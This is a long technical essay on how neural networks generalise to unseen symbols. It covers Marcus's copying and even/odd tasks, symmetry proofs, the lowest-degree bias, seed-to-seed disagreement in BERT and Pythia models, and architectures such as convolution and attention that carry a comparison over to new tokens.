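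With three active units per letter, the networks generalised partially. On average they rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, but not at the correct values of 1 and 0. Brugiapaglia and colleagues leave readers to decide whether this is an exception to Marcus's claim. By his definition it mostly isn't, because Y usually lay inside the training space, where he expected networks to generalise some of the time. If 24 training letters each switch on three random units out of 26, there is about an 85 per cent chance that each of Y's three units was on for at least one training letter. In most runs, Y was therefore a new combination of familiar features.

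Overlap does not guarantee even partial success. Tupper and Shahriari had also tried a distributed encoding, in which each letter was a random string of 26 ones and zeros. Those networks gave YY and ZZ scores above 0.5, but scored YZ and ZY just as highly. The two studies also differed in their hidden units and training procedures, so we cannot tell from the results why one kind of overlapping code helped and the other did not.

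Even with overlapping codes, one can construct inputs on which the network fails. The 24 training letters span at most 24 dimensions, so a code of 26 or more numbers leaves room for two new vectors, **p** and **q**, of equal length and at right angles to each other and to every training letter. A reflection can exchange **p** and **q** in the second position without affecting any training word, so by the theorem the network's ratings of **pp** and **pq** have the same distribution. Brugiapaglia and colleagues concede that **p** and **q** need not be the code of any letter. A network given only real letters may never receive such an input.

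### A better classifier makes sameness harder

In their other experiment, Brugiapaglia and colleagues let a network learn the encoding. An image network first learned to recognise handwritten digits, giving each image ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A second network received the probabilities for two images and had to judge whether they showed the same digit. It trained on 800 matching and 1,600 non-matching pairs, made from 80 images of the digits 0 to 7. The test included pairs with an 8 or a 9. Brugiapaglia and colleagues again averaged the results over 40 runs.

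The second network handled new images of the digits 0 to 7 very well. It did better with 8s and 9s when its image network was less accurate. After a single pass through the training images, the image network's outputs were still uncertain for many digits, and the fully connected networks that rated pairs for sameness gave 88 and 99 high ratings. The version with one hidden layer did best. After 12 passes, when the image network was most accurate on new images, generalisation to 8s and 9s was weaker. With three hidden layers, hardly any pattern remained.

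A perfect classifier would give an 8 a probability of 1 for "8" and 0 for everything else, which is a one-hot code. The units for 8 and 9 would then stay at 0 throughout the second network's training. An uncertain classifier gives an 8 some probability of being a 3 or a 5, and gives some 3s and 5s a small probability of being an 8, so the codes overlap. This experiment therefore varied the overlap, and the results changed as the theory suggests, although learned codes do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly.

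### One table of codes for both positions

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, object that feeding one-hot codes directly into a fully connected network is unusual and unhelpful. Current practice is to first pass each symbol through an embedding, a table of weights that gives each symbol its own list of numbers. The network uses the same table for every position.

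The proof fails with a shared table because exchanging the entries for Y and Z affects both positions at once, so YY becomes ZZ and YZ becomes ZY. The symmetry still implies that YY and ZZ have the same distribution of ratings, but both are good words, so no error follows. Turning YY into YZ would require changing Y in only one position, which is impossible by exchanging entries in a shared table.

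A network can still fail even if the proof does not apply to it, so Tong and Pehlevan ran an experiment. They trained a network with an embedding and four hidden layers on half of a set of symbols, using 10,000 batches of 128 pairs, and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy on unseen symbols was well above chance when the whole set had more than about 512 symbols, and almost perfect when it had more than about 4,096.

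The untrained weights are useful in this network. No training example has activated the weights in an unseen symbol's embedding, so the embedding remains a random list of numbers. But the list is the same in both positions and differs from every other symbol's list, which is all a comparison requires. If the embeddings started at zero, YY and YZ would be identical inputs.

A recurrent network also applies the same weights to each item in a sequence. Brugiapaglia and colleagues state a version of their theorem for recurrent networks, but the last step of the proof is wrong because it exchanges Y and Z only in the second position. In their experiments, LSTMs, which are recurrent networks designed to retain information for longer, still failed with both the one-hot codes and the codes at right angles. Sharing weights removes the guarantee of failure, but 24 letters were apparently too few for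 these networks to learn the comparison.

In later work, far fewer symbols were enough. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, represented each symbol by a random list of numbers, the same in both positions, and used a network with one hidden layer and no biases. They first worked out by hand how four hidden units could do the task. Let *s* be the sum of the numbers in the first symbol's list and *t* the sum for the second. The four units compute

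|*s* + *t*| − ρ|*s* − *t*|

and the network answers "same" if the result is positive. For two identical symbols the second term is 0, so the answer is always right. For two different symbols the answer is right with probability (2/π) × arctan ρ, which is 50 per cent if ρ is 1 and about 94 per cent if ρ is 10.

Training can find weights of this kind, but whether it does depends on how much the hidden units change. Their responses change substantially in what Tong and Pehlevan call the rich regime. An approximate formula for this regime gives an accuracy on unseen symbols of 75 per cent after training on two symbols and about 97 per cent after five, regardless of list length, and simulations closely matched it. In the lazy regime, which includes the very wide networks of the kernel formula, the hidden units hardly change, and the number of training symbols needed may grow with the square of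 the list length.

Learning from five symbols is compatible with the failure on codes at right angles, because long random lists are only almost at right angles to one another. A new random list nearly always overlaps slightly with the training lists. In a network without biases, halving the input halves the output without changing its sign, so even a slight overlap can decide the answer if the trained part of the weights outweighs what remains of their starting values. If the overlap is exactly zero, the theorem applies, and a network trained by gradient descent can't tell the pairs apart except by luck.

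Tong and Pehlevan also trained fully connected networks on pairs of random dot patterns and pairs of shapes made from five squares. The richer networks again needed fewer training patterns to judge new ones. In a test with photographs, "same" meant only that both images belonged to the same category. The richest network did worst on this test, possibly because it had fitted individual training images too closely.

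### Judging sameness and producing a copy

The theorems confirm two of Marcus's claims: that training does not find suitable weights even though such weights exist, and that more examples of the same kind would not help.

However, the theorems concern judging sameness, which is not one-to-one in his sense, whereas his main case was copying.

The swap argument extends to copying if there are at least two unseen symbols. Suppose a network learns to copy the letters A to X, with one input unit and one output unit for each of the 26 letters. Exchanging the input weights of Y and Z leaves the training data unchanged, so the Y output has the same distribution whether the input is Y or Z. That output should be 1 for input Y and 0 for input Z, so its average squared error is at least 0.25 for at least one of the two inputs.

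A shared table of codes does not help with copying in this way. Exchanging Y and Z throughout the table turns the input Y into the input Z, but the output units have their own weights, which do not change. Likewise, when a simple recurrent network completes "a blicket is a" and "a dax is a" and both nouns are new, it activates the *blicket* output equally after both phrases, on average over seeds. The proof for judging sameness therefore depends on a way of presenting the input that few designers would now choose, but the proof for copying covers a much wider range of networks, including the one Marcus used for his sentences.

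The proof does not quite cover Marcus's even/odd task, because only one input unit is silent during training and there is no second silent unit to exchange it with. Symmetry alone therefore cannot rule out a network that switches on the last output whenever the last input is active. It also cannot rule out a network that outputs *blicket* for every new word, which would be right if *blicket* were the only new word in the test. In practice, the network fails because the correct output unit has learned to stay off. That part of Marcus's case still rests on the update rule and his simulations.

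## How much do separately trained networks disagree on unseen inputs?

Hinton trained his family-tree network twice on the same 100 facts, and the two runs gave different answers for one of the four facts left out. The order of the facts had no effect, because he added up the corrections from all 100 before changing any weight. The only random part of the procedure was the choice of initial weights, between −0.3 and +0.3, so the runs differed only in those weights.

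The disagreement may have been slight. Hinton counted an answer as right if the correct person's output unit was above 0.5 and every other output unit was below 0.5. On the training facts the correct units were above 0.8 and the rest below 0.2, but on the test facts the gap was narrower. The network also tended to weakly activate the unit for the matching person in the other family. One miss in eight answers is too little evidence to show how often such networks disagree.

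The initial weights probably contributed to the miss by determining which of several good solutions the network reached, not by staying at their starting values. Everyone in the test facts had appeared in training, and Hinton used weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each of 1,500 training sweeps. Decay at that rate removes about 95 per cent of any starting value that training does not restore. In a network without hidden layers, the starting weights affect the final answer only through the part that training cannot change. With hidden layers, they can also lead training to a different solution.

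### The lowest-degree fit

Many functions can fit the same training data but differ on other inputs. If training always led to the same function, separately trained networks would agree even on inputs unlike any in their training data. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of consistency. They trained networks on every input in one part of a domain, left out the rest, and worked out which function each network had learned.

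Their inputs are lists of −1s and +1s. Any function of such inputs has exactly one expression as a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of different inputs. A majority vote among three inputs, for example, is ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃). The degree of a term is the number of inputs it multiplies, so a constant has degree 0, *x*₁ has degree 1 and *x*₁*x*₂ has degree 2.

Suppose the target is *x*₁*x*₂, but *x*₂ is +1 in every training example. The function *x*₁ then fits the data just as well as the target, and so does any mixture of the two:

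(1 − α)*x*₁ + α*x*₁*x*₂

When *x*₂ is +1, this equals *x*₁ for any α. When *x*₂ is −1, it equals (1 − 2α)*x*₁, while the right answer is −*x*₁. A network with α = 1 has therefore learned the target, while one with α = 0 ignores *x*₂ and gets every unseen input wrong. Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage and found that it was close to 0 for several kinds of network, which had learned *x*₁, the fit with the lower degree.

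In general, the simpler of two fits is the one with the smaller sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree where their sums differ. One fit is always simpler than all the others.

Abbe and colleagues proved that training leads to this fit in a simplified network, whose hidden weights stay random while training adjusts only the output weights, starting from zero. A product of *k* of the *d* inputs contributes to the hidden units with an average squared strength of order 1/*d*ᵏ. High-degree terms are therefore weak in the hidden units and need large output weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data, so it avoids high-degree terms wherever lower-degree ones can replace them. This preference becomes complete as *d* grows.

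The proof holds only for certain activation functions, which don't include the popular ReLU. In one test, a ReLU network could use either a product of three inputs or the same product multiplied by a fourth input that was always +1. It gave both terms equal coefficients, so when the fourth input changes to −1, they cancel and that part of the output is 0.

Abbe and colleagues also proved versions for linear networks with hidden layers. A frozen input, one that is always +1, receives the same corrections as a first-layer bias, so the network has several ways to produce a constant. If all the starting values are small, the output bias changes much faster than the other parameters, because small weights scale down every other correction. The output bias therefore accounts for the constant before the frozen input has contributed much. In a network with no hidden layer, a frozen input and a bias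 contribute equally.

### The even/odd task again

Abbe and colleagues do not discuss Marcus's even/odd task, but their rule can be applied to it. Let −1 stand for the digit 0 and +1 for the digit 1. The first nine digits vary freely in training, so the lowest-degree fit for each of the first nine outputs is the corresponding input digit, with degree 1. The last output is −1 in every training example. Copying the last input digit (degree 1) and always outputting −1 (degree 0) both fit, so the rule selects the constant −1. Given ten 1s, the network should output nine 1s and a 0, as Marcus observed, and it should do so for every seed.

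With Marcus's original code of 0 and 1, the weights leaving the last digit never change, so the prediction also requires them to start out small compared with the trained weights.

In Marcus's four-digit example, the first and third digits always agree in training. Under the same rule, the lowest-degree fit for the first output is ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₃, whose squared coefficients sum to ½, compared with 1 for copying either digit. When the two digits differ, this fit gives 0, which is a tie, so the starting weights determine the answer, as they did in the linear network.

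The lowest-degree fit can also give a value that the target never takes. In another experiment the target was again *x*₁*x*₂, and training left out the inputs where both were −1. The lowest-degree fit is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which gives −3 for the missing case, although the target is always −1 or +1. Averaged over ten runs, a transformer with 15 inputs learned almost exactly this function.

### Designs that break the rule

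Other networks followed the rule less closely. A fully connected network with four hidden layers learned a mixture that included the higher-degree term, and larger learning rates could increase that term's share.

The results for transformers depended on design details. In their main experiments, Abbe and colleagues let every position in the input draw on every other. Language models usually use causal attention, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. Most transformers also receive information about each item's position. Abbe and colleagues trained causal transformers with and without this information to multiply two of 16 inputs, one of which was always +1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the leakage α over ten seeds for some of the placements they tried.

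| Inputs multiplied | Input held at +1 | α without position information | α with position information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1st | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.02 |
| 1st and 2nd | 2nd | −0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| 3rd and 9th | 3rd | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| 15th and 16th | 15th | 0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| 15th and 16th | 16th | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |

Networks that differ only in seed disagree much less than networks that differ in design or placement. On this task, a researcher who knew the design could usually predict a network's answer to an unseen input without knowing the seed.

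The exceptions are the two cases with α near ½. If α is 0.55, the output for an unseen input is −0.1 times the other input, which is barely on the right side of zero. If α is 0.47, the output is 0.06 times that input, barely on the wrong side. If α is normally distributed across seeds, about one run in nine would get the sign wrong in the first case, and nearly one in four would get it right in the second. So a small spread between seeds can produce frequent disagreement when the average α is close to the cut-off of ½.

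Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found a clearer exception. They trained a causal transformer to report whether all 20 digits in a list were 1. In half of the training examples every digit was 1, and in the other half there was a single 0 in one of the first 15 places. They then tested it on lists with the 0 in one of the last five places, which had always held a 1 in training.

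The lowest-degree fit doesn't depend on digits that never vary in training. It would label every test item "all 1s" and score 50 per cent, because half the items were all 1s, whereas the transformer scored 100 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues suggest an explanation: transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. RASP-L is a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A single line can search the whole list for a 0, and restricting the search to the first 15 places would make the program longer without improving the fit. They add that the result does not hold for fully connected networks, so it does not conflict with Marcus's simulations.

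Abbe and colleagues replied that this is a boundary case because the target depends on every input. They trained a transformer on the product of four inputs, one of which was held constant. With no other inputs, the transformer almost recovered the true function, but as they added irrelevant inputs, it soon learned the lowest-degree fit instead. This result supports their reply but doesn't test it directly, because the task was to compute a product, not to search for a 0.

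The rule is also less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, give an example in which the target is always 1 and the first input is always 1 in training. The obvious fit is the constant 1. If every other input has at least three possible values, a network with random hidden weights and the activation function (1 + *x*)² instead approaches

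⅖*x*₁ + ⅗

This function equals 1 throughout training but falls to 0.6 when *x*₁ is 0. In a simulation with 15 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, the network came close to it.

Pushkin and colleagues proved that very small random hidden weights restore the lowest-degree rule, provided the number of inputs stays the same. A code that represents the values as points on a circle in the complex plane also restores it. Their transformers followed the rule in some experiments but not in others. Even where the rule fails, the outcome need not be arbitrary, because the limiting function above is the same for every seed.

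### One hundred copies of BERT

These experiments used small artificial tasks, often ones where one way of fitting the data was much simpler than the others. There are more ways to fit natural language data, and the random seed can matter far more there.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a particular task, in this case deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started with the same BERT weights, but they differed in the random initial weights of a small classifier added on top and in the order of the training examples.

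The 100 copies' accuracy on new examples of the same kind ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the examples. All 100 copies got 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right, and all 100 got 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether both sentences contain the same words will answer that it does. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on examples with subject and object swapped, where guessing would give 50, and from 5 to 55 per cent across the whole category of misleading word overlap. The copies were reasonably consistent on the other five categories.

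This is not a test outside the training space in Marcus's sense, since the words are ordinary. But checking for shared words and attending to grammar rarely give different answers on the training sentences, much as *x*₁ and *x*₁*x*₂ agree when *x*₂ is always +1. Unlike most of the networks that Abbe and colleagues trained, the 100 copies did not settle on one solution. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training is about equally likely to reach many different solutions. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for the general problem that the training data and the usual test scores do not determine which of several solutions a network has learned.

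Later work supports the idea of separate solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that, among the same 100 copies, those that did well on misleading overlap and those that did badly lie in two separate regions of low error. Moving between them means passing through weights with higher error, so further training is unlikely to bring the groups together.

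Networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks can vary just as widely. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Weber and colleagues, who trained 50 copies of one network to replace symbols in a sequence. The copies consistently scored above 99 per cent on familiar kinds of input, but on one unfamiliar kind their scores ranged from almost 0 to over 90 per cent. Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to apply lookup tables in combination. Most failed on new combinations, but a few generalised well. Someone who trained only one network on either task could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the design.

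Some apparent disagreement arises because test sets are limited in size. Two networks that would do equally well on unlimited examples can still get different scores on a few hundred. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences, using two sizes of BERT fine-tuned 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 on unlimited examples. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's spread therefore came from the particular test examples, while the larger model's runs differed in quality. A range of 0 to 66 per cent is much too wide to be explained by the limited size of a test set.

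### Language models trained from the beginning

All the copies of BERT shared the same pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Measuring how much the seed matters at that stage requires repeating the pretraining with different seeds, which is expensive.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did this for small models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters (weights and biases). They added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes. Each seed set both the initial weights and the way the training text was shuffled and packed into batches.

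Models trained from different seeds had similar accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests, but their answers to individual questions often differed. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was about 0.7 early in training, probably because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers, and later settled at about 0.5. If the answers were spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions.

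Two of the 50 runs, both of the largest size, went visibly wrong, with sudden jumps in training error and lower final scores. Little in the overall scores of the other 48 suggests that they would answer many questions differently.

### Initial weights and data order

Most of these comparisons changed the initial weights and the data order together. Marcus's argument concerns the initial weights, so it matters how much of the disagreement they cause.

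*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the initial weights and the data order, separately and together, in models with 300 million parameters, training five models for each condition. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, changing both would give about 0.0105. Five models per condition are too few to rule that out, but the figures fit the paper's explanation that any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation.

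*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in larger models, which had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Across eight seeds, accuracy on several tests varied greatly, even when the data order stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed. The models' ability to predict ordinary text varied much less. The copies of BERT also had similar scores on familiar material and very different scores on unfamiliar material.

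The PolyPythias collection also includes models meant to separate the effects of initial weights and data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them and tentatively concluded that data order may cause somewhat more variation than initial weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the released models labelled as having different initial weights have the same initial weights and data order as the original model. The comparison therefore cannot show the effect of initial weights.

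The table that turns tokens into numbers contains some padding rows, which give a clue to a model's initial weights because no training text uses them. Only weight decay changes these rows, and it shrinks them but keeps the pattern of their random starting values. The same is true of the weights leaving an input unit that is always zero during training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) mentions other work showing that language models retain fingerprints of their training seed.

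The mislabelled models started with the same weights and data order as the original, but by the end of training their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained on a different order. So fixing the seed does not guarantee the same network if something else in training changes.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) makes the most thorough attempt to separate the effects of initial weights and data order. In one comparison, the pretraining seed, which sets both, accounted for 89.9 per cent of the variation in how well models generalised after fine-tuning. The researchers then paired the initial weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from every other seed, and pretrained all 90 new combinations in full.

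On this evidence, high scores came from particular combinations of initial weights and data order, not from either factor alone. A seed's original score barely correlated with how well its initial weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The best of the ten original seeds averaged only 0.15 when its initial weights were paired with other data orders, and 0.18 when its data order was paired with other initial weights. But each combination had only one run, so small disturbances like those that separated the mislabelled models from their original could have produced some of this pattern.

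## Which network designs generalise to unseen symbols?

On the even/odd task, a fully connected network fails because nothing it learns about the other digits carries over to the last one. Every design that succeeds applies some shared weight or operation to both the familiar items and the new one. The designs differ in what is shared and in how much of the answer the designer builds in.

### One unit for a whole number

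In Marcus's own copying network, which has a single weight of 1.0, a new number is just another level of activation on the same input unit. *Relations between Variables* adds that training can hardly go wrong, because with a bias the network can compute only functions of the form *mx* + *b*, such as copying and doubling, and two examples are enough to determine *m* and *b*. For the same reason, it can't learn arbitrary pairings, such as which telephone number goes with each place in a phone book. It also isn't obvious how a single unit could join a verb to its suffix. Marcus counts this network, like Shultz's model of the infants, as implementing variables rather than eliminating them.

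In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) used the same idea in one of four solutions to the even/odd task, which Marcus had raised again in an essay on deep learning. They trained networks without hidden layers on the even numbers from 0 to 30, written as five binary digits, and tested them on the odd numbers from 1 to 31.

| Network | Squared error on odd numbers |
|---|---|
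| Plain | 0.99 |
| Digits converted to a single number | 0.000008 |
| Code reversed, with 0 for a 1 and 1 for a 0 | 0.000010 |
| Convolutional | 0.000032 |
| Weights forced to preserve length | 0.000041 |

If the plain network's error of 0.99 is a sum over the five digits, it matches the error from copying four digits correctly and putting a 0 in the last place.

Converting the digits to an ordinary number before the network receives them gave the best score. The network then only has to learn to copy that number, and 31 is one more than the largest value in training. Mitchell and colleagues thought this was probably the only practically sensible solution of the four, but conceded that it cheats by avoiding the central difficulty. The conversion supplies information that the even numbers don't contain, namely how the last digit relates to the others.

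Reversing the code works for the same reason as coding the digits as −1 and +1 in a linear network without a bias. The last input unit is active in every training example, so its weights change. Mitchell and colleagues called this "at best a cheap hack", because it stops working if two digits never vary. Both of their units would then be on throughout training, and the training examples would not determine which unit to copy to which output.

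The length-preserving network has a similar weakness, since its design guarantees the right output for only one untrained digit. Its weights must form an orthogonal matrix, so the weights leaving one digit are at right angles to those leaving any other. Training makes each of the first four digits feed only its own output. The last digit can then feed only the last output, with a weight of 1 or −1, and the network removes the minus sign by taking the absolute value. With two untrained digits, however, the network could swap them and still have an orthogonal matrix.

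### Sharing weights between positions

Of the four networks, only the convolutional one keeps the five digits separate and would still work if several of them were untrained. Convolution is standard in image recognition, where a network has to recognise a dog in the top left corner after seeing dogs only in the bottom right. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position, so each output is the same weighted sum of the digits around its own position. Training on the first four digits gives the filter a weight of 1 for the digit at its centre and 0 for the neighbours. The last output copies its digit too, because it uses the same filter and the last digit has no weights of its own that could keep their random starting values.

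The same network can handle numbers of any length. It can also learn to multiply by 2 by giving all the weight to each digit's right-hand neighbour, because doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, measured how much the starting weights matter. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one on the same 16 even numbers, from 100 random initialisations each. They counted an answer as correct only if all five digits were correct. Both networks copied every even number. On the odd numbers, the fully connected network copied an average of 12 per cent correctly, and the convolutional network averaged 100 per cent.

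The 12 per cent comes from lucky initial values of the untrained weights, like seed B's in the three-digit example. The convolutional network doesn't depend on this luck. A fully connected network can compute every function that the convolutional network can and many more, including wrong ones that also fit the even numbers. The convolutional network succeeds because it cannot compute those wrong functions.

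The training examples also fit the rule "copy the first four digits and put a 0 at the end". If that had been the intended rule, the convolutional network would have failed and most fully connected ones would have done better. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that the data alone do not determine how to respond to a kind of variation that is absent from training. People choose copying because they notice that the same two symbols appear in every position and that input and output positions correspond. Mitchell and Bowers imagined a version of the task with different arbitrary symbols at each position and the output order scrambled, so that *!h\*7@* might become *8j?:y*. People would find it much harder to extend that mapping to a new symbol. For a fully connected network, the task is something like the scrambled one even when the digits are in order, because the network's design does not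 specify which input corresponds to which output.

#### Words in place of positions

Mitchell and Bowers then turned to the infant experiment, where the test strings contain new syllables. They used a one-hot encoding and had the network classify three-syllable strings as ABA or ABB. They shared weights between syllables, because sharing them between positions would not help here. The input is a table with a row for each of 12 syllables and a column for each of the three positions in the string. For *wo fe wo*, the row for *wo* reads 1, 0, 1 and the row for *fe* reads 0, 1, 0. For *wo fe fe*, the rows are 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1. The network applies the same filters to every row and passes on the strongest response, so a filter that responds to 1, 0, 1 detects ABA whichever syllable produces that pattern.

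After training on 32 strings, the convolutional network labelled all four test strings correctly in each of 100 runs. A version without shared weights averaged 45 per cent accuracy, slightly below chance.

This network models the logic of the task better than it models the infants. It learned from labelled examples of both patterns, whereas each infant heard only one pattern and no labels. The table also makes the task much easier by putting all the occurrences of a syllable in one row. A repetition then appears as two 1s side by side or one space apart, so the network never has to compare two syllables.

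#### Variables or symmetry?

Marcus could reply that convolution builds in what it is supposed to replace. *Relations between Variables* compares a computer's copy instruction to pouring water between two rows of buckets, because the machine performs the same operation on every bit in parallel. A filter with a weight of 1 at its centre copies its input in the same way. Marcus does not object to building in such machinery. Mitchell and Bowers mention that he lists ten abilities he thinks any human-like mind must have innately, including recognising an object wherever it appears.

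They argue that variables and weight sharing are two ways of implementing the same symmetry. A symmetry here is a change to the input that leaves the output the same or changes it in a corresponding way. For example, replacing *ti* with *li* in *ga ti ti* gives *ga li li*, which still has the pattern ABB. A rule with variables respects this symmetry because it doesn't refer to any particular syllable, and the convolutional network does so because it has an identical copy of the rule for every syllable.

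This account also fits the proofs that fully connected networks fail. Those proofs rely on the fact that training treats any rearrangement of the input units alike. This symmetry is unhelpful because it includes rearrangements that turn YY into YZ. A network needs the symmetries of its task and no others. Describing designs by their symmetries is more precise than arguing about whether a network "has variables", but it leaves open Marcus's question of where the right symmetry comes from. Mitchell and Bowers worked out the symmetry for each task themselves and built a different network for each. They also doubt that the brain performs convolution in this form.

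### Units that compute differences

Another approach is to build the comparison into the network. In *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, Kopparti and Weyde (2019) trained networks to decide whether two strings of binary digits are equal. They added units that each compute |*x* − *y*| for one pair of corresponding digits. For 1011 and 1001, these units output 0, 0, 1 and 0. Two strings are equal exactly when every difference is 0, so the rest of the network only has to learn to answer "different" when any of these units outputs 1.

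Averaged over ten runs for each design, networks without difference units scored between 48 and 55 per cent on new pairs of strings from 2 to 100 digits long, where guessing gives 50. Using five hidden layers raised this to 61 per cent. Kopparti and Weyde's abstract gives 61 per cent as the highest score for such networks, but elsewhere they report up to 68 per cent when they used 95 per cent of the available pairs for training. Networks with difference units beside the first hidden layer scored 100 per cent, and for ten-digit strings a tenth of the data was enough. Networks with the units among the inputs mostly scored between 60 and 75 per cent.

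The plain networks' failure here has little to do with untrained weights. In ten-digit strings, every digit is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1 in training, so the test pairs lie inside Marcus's training space. In one experiment, every test string had appeared in both positions during training, as part of unequal pairs, yet the plain networks scored only 52 per cent on the test pairs. They labelled all their training pairs correctly, so they must have fitted them in some way other than testing whether the two strings were equal.

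Marcus objected to comparison units when Gasser and Colunga used them to model the infants, because such units work for any pair before training begins. The same objection applies to Kopparti and Weyde's units. These also help only with tasks that depend on the comparison the designer chose. When Kopparti and Weyde changed the task to deciding whether one string was the reverse of the other, the units compared the wrong digits, and accuracy fell to 58 per cent. The units did help with some other tasks, such as deciding which of two strings is the larger number.

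### How a transformer compares tokens

The transformer's main operation, attention, compares the items in a sequence with one another, using the same weights for every pair. Nobody designed the transformer specifically for copying digits or recognising ABA.

A transformer replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that is random before training. Attention then scores each pair of positions by multiplying their two lists together through a table of weights. At each position, a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Attention passes the tokens' lists through another table of weights and mixes the results in those shares to produce the output for that position.

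Suppose the weights in the scoring step simply multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. If each list has 128 random numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to about 1, a token's score with itself is about 1. Its score with a different token is close to 0, typically within about 0.09. The string YZY then produces approximately this table of scores:

| | Y | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
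| **Y** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Z** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Y** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

ABA produces the same table, and YZZ produces a different one. As in Tong and Pehlevan's network with a shared table, the unseen symbols' random lists are enough to compare them. The random number that made Marcus's network get the last digit wrong now identifies a symbol.

### A theorem for unseen symbols

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn from such comparisons. Their labelled templates, such as αα and αβ, can also contain fixed text. One pair of templates represents two short programs that both set a variable α to 1 and a variable β to −1. The program that then prints α is labelled +1, and the one that prints β is labelled −1.

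Theorem 3.4 covers any finite set of templates, provided that no string fits two of them and that they all end in the same marker. For any string that fits a template, whether or not its symbols appeared in training, the difference between the network's output and the correct label is at most

*C*√(log(1/δ)/*n*) + *C*√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−*cn*). Here *n* is the number of training examples, δ is a small probability that the reader can choose, and *c* and *C* are constants that depend on the task and the network's settings.

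The term with *n* allows for random errors in the labels. The other term depends on ρ, which measures how diverse the symbols are. ρ is 1 divided by the frequency of the symbol that occurs most often in the examples of any one template. If each program uses two of *m* equally common names, every name occurs in a fraction 2/*m* of the programs, so ρ is *m*/2. With 50 names, √(1/ρ) is 0.2, and with 5,000 it is 0.02. More examples with the same 50 names would not reduce this term.

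The proof, like the formula for very wide networks, uses a kernel, which measures how similar two strings are. The network's answer to a new string is a weighted sum of that string's similarities to the training examples. For illustration, suppose the task is to tell αα (label +1) from αβ (label −1), and two strings with no symbols in common have a similarity of 0.6 if they fit the same template and 0.4 if they don't. Training can give the αα examples a total weight of 5 and the αβ examples a total weight of −5. The answer is then 5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = 1 for the unseen string YY and 5 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.6 = −1 for YZ, both of which are correct.

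In a fully connected network with one-hot codes, all these similarities would be equal, so the network cannot distinguish YY from YZ. The longest part of the proof shows that, for almost every choice of a transformer's settings, its similarities do differ enough.

Diversity matters because the calculation assumes that the strings share no symbols. When two training examples share a symbol by chance, their similarity is no longer 0.6 or 0.4. The more often this happens, the further the weights are from the ideal ones.

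The theorem describes a much simplified transformer. It has a single layer of infinite width, infinitely large embeddings and attention heads, and hidden units that use a cosine function, which real models do not use. Training adjusts only the last layer, in infinitely small steps, and leaves everything else at its random starting values. The theorem is unexpectedly relevant to Marcus because it shows that a network can generalise to unseen symbols even when its embeddings and attention weights are untrained.

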